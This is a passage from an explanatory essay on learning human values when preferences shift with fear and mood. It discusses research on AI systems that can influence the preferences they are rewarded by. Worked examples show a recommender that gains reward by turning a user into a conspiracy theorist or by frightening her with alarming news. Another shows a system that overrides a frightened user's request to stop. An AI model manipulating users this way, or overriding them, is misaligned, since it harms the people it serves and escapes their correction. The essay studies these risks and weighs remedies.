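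Each of these would rule out some of the five explanations, but each can be wrong. The last, for example, would dismiss a sudden but sincere change of heart. Relying on what people disown is also risky because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help a value learner infer what that person wants. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. An experiment that tells people about a smell gives similar evidence about how they arrived at a rating.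 But someone still has to interpret the reasoning, and that again requires assumptions.

### Systems that can cause the fear they respond to

An AI system can also be the source of the cue. If it chooses which news Ruth reads, it can affect how frightened she is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In their model, how a person evaluates the system's actions depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes emotions, beliefs and preferences, and those actions can change that state.

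One of their examples is Bob, who at first hates being shown conspiracy theories but would love them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one earns a reward of −100, and each one after that earns 100. A system that maximises total reward, and scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, should therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it expects to interact with him for more than two steps.

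Fear could work in the same way. Suppose Ruth, when calm, rates a day of ordinary news at 5 and a day of alarming news at −10. The alarming news frightens her, and once frightened, she rates each further day of it at 8. Over 30 days, her ratings total 150 for ordinary news and $-10 + 29 \times 8 = 222$ for alarming news. The total for alarming news is higher from the seventh day. Training a system to maximise her ratings is therefore enough to make it frighten her, even if nobody programs it to.

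If the system planned only a few days ahead, it would lose this incentive but would still have an incentive to use tricks that work immediately. Carroll and colleagues discuss clickbait, which raises engagement today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

The underlying difficulty is deciding whose evaluation should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to Ruth.

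| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth's on each day, calm or frightened | Rewards frightening her if that makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth's at the end, looking back | Rewards any influence that leaves her approving |
| Initial reward | Ruth's at the start | Locks in whatever state she was in when developers asked |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth's as she would have been without the system | Gives up on helping her judge better than she would have alone |
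| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth's on each day, but the system may not alter how her state develops | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Ruth's today, with no planning ahead | Allows influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen version of Ruth, such as a calm and informed one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every version of Ruth, who must each find the system at least as good as none | May permit only doing nothing |

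Under the initial reward, the system gains nothing by making Ruth easier to please later. But if developers collected her ratings in August, the system would go on supplying what she wanted when frightened, even after she had calmed down, and might frighten her again to do so. Basing the evaluation on natural shifts handles this better in principle, because it would count fear that follows a real bombing but not fear that the system created. It requires a good estimate of how Ruth would have felt without the system, though, which is hard to get for someone who uses it every day.

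The last objective resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, since both allow an action only where all versions of a person agree. The objective would allow a warning about an unexploded bomb in Ruth's street, because she would want it whether calm or frightened, but not a stream of alarming stories, which she objects to when calm. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious, and they doubt that a perfect one exists.

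A system that dismisses Ruth's fear as a bias creates a different risk. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that regards someone as irrational can often serve that person's supposed values better by overriding their decisions. A system that counted only Ruth's calm judgments would have a reason to ignore her when she is frightened and asks it to stop.

### Remedies and what they cost

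The most direct remedy is to ask people on different days and in different moods. This reduces random error and prevents one bad week from deciding the result. The answers are still averaged over the circumstances in which people gave them, so if Ruth is frightened a quarter of the time, her average support for detention is 45 rather than 40. Repeated surveys also lose participants. Of the 82 people who signed up for the larger kidney study, 29 gave all 600 answers and 52 gave at least half. Those who stay may be more patient or more decided than those who leave. Boerstler and colleagues suggest repeating questions when the stakes are high and the answers are hard. This is sensible because repeating easy questions would mostly confirm the first answers.

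Recording at least some of the context is easier. A date and a rough location are enough to show that an answer came from London in the month after a bombing, and a developer can then compare it with answers from other months or cities. The survey should also ask what people believe, such as how many attacks they expect, to distinguish changed values from changed beliefs about the facts. Estimating a cue's effect on one person is impractical. With random error of 8 points per rating, estimating that person's shift with a standard error of one point would take about 130 ratings with the cue and 130 without it.

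Moods are harder to record than dates. Asking people how disgusted or afraid they feel may draw their attention to the source of the feeling and weaken its effect on their judgments. This is a nuisance for experimenters studying the effect, but a developer who wants judgments without it might welcome the change, provided people don't overcorrect. Privacy is a more serious problem. A record of when each user is frightened, and of what they agree to in that state, would give a system the information it needs to exploit their fear.

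Asking again later works well for brief shocks, but the right delay depends on the cue. After a bad smell, an hour in another room should be enough. After the 2005 London bombings, people's fear stayed high for at least four months, so a second survey two weeks later would have found many still afraid. Some decisions can't wait that long. The later answer also isn't necessarily better, since it has its own random error and people may have grown complacent about a danger that remains.

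Finally, a developer can show people their conflicting answers, explain what may have influenced each one, and ask which they stand by. Of these remedies, only this one lets people say whether a shift was a mistake, which is one of the assumptions a system can't infer from behaviour. It takes the most time per answer, so it suits a few important questions better than thousands of routine ratings. Fear or wording can also affect which answer people endorse, so the developer should ask more than once and vary the order of the two answers. A system that earns more reward from one of the answers shouldn't explain them.

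If Ruth still stands by 40 when calm and 60 when afraid, given the same facts both times, the system can store the range instead of a single number such as 50, which would describe a view she has never held. It can then act when every value in the range supports the same action, and refer other cases to a person. This makes the system slower and less useful on the questions where her answers differ.
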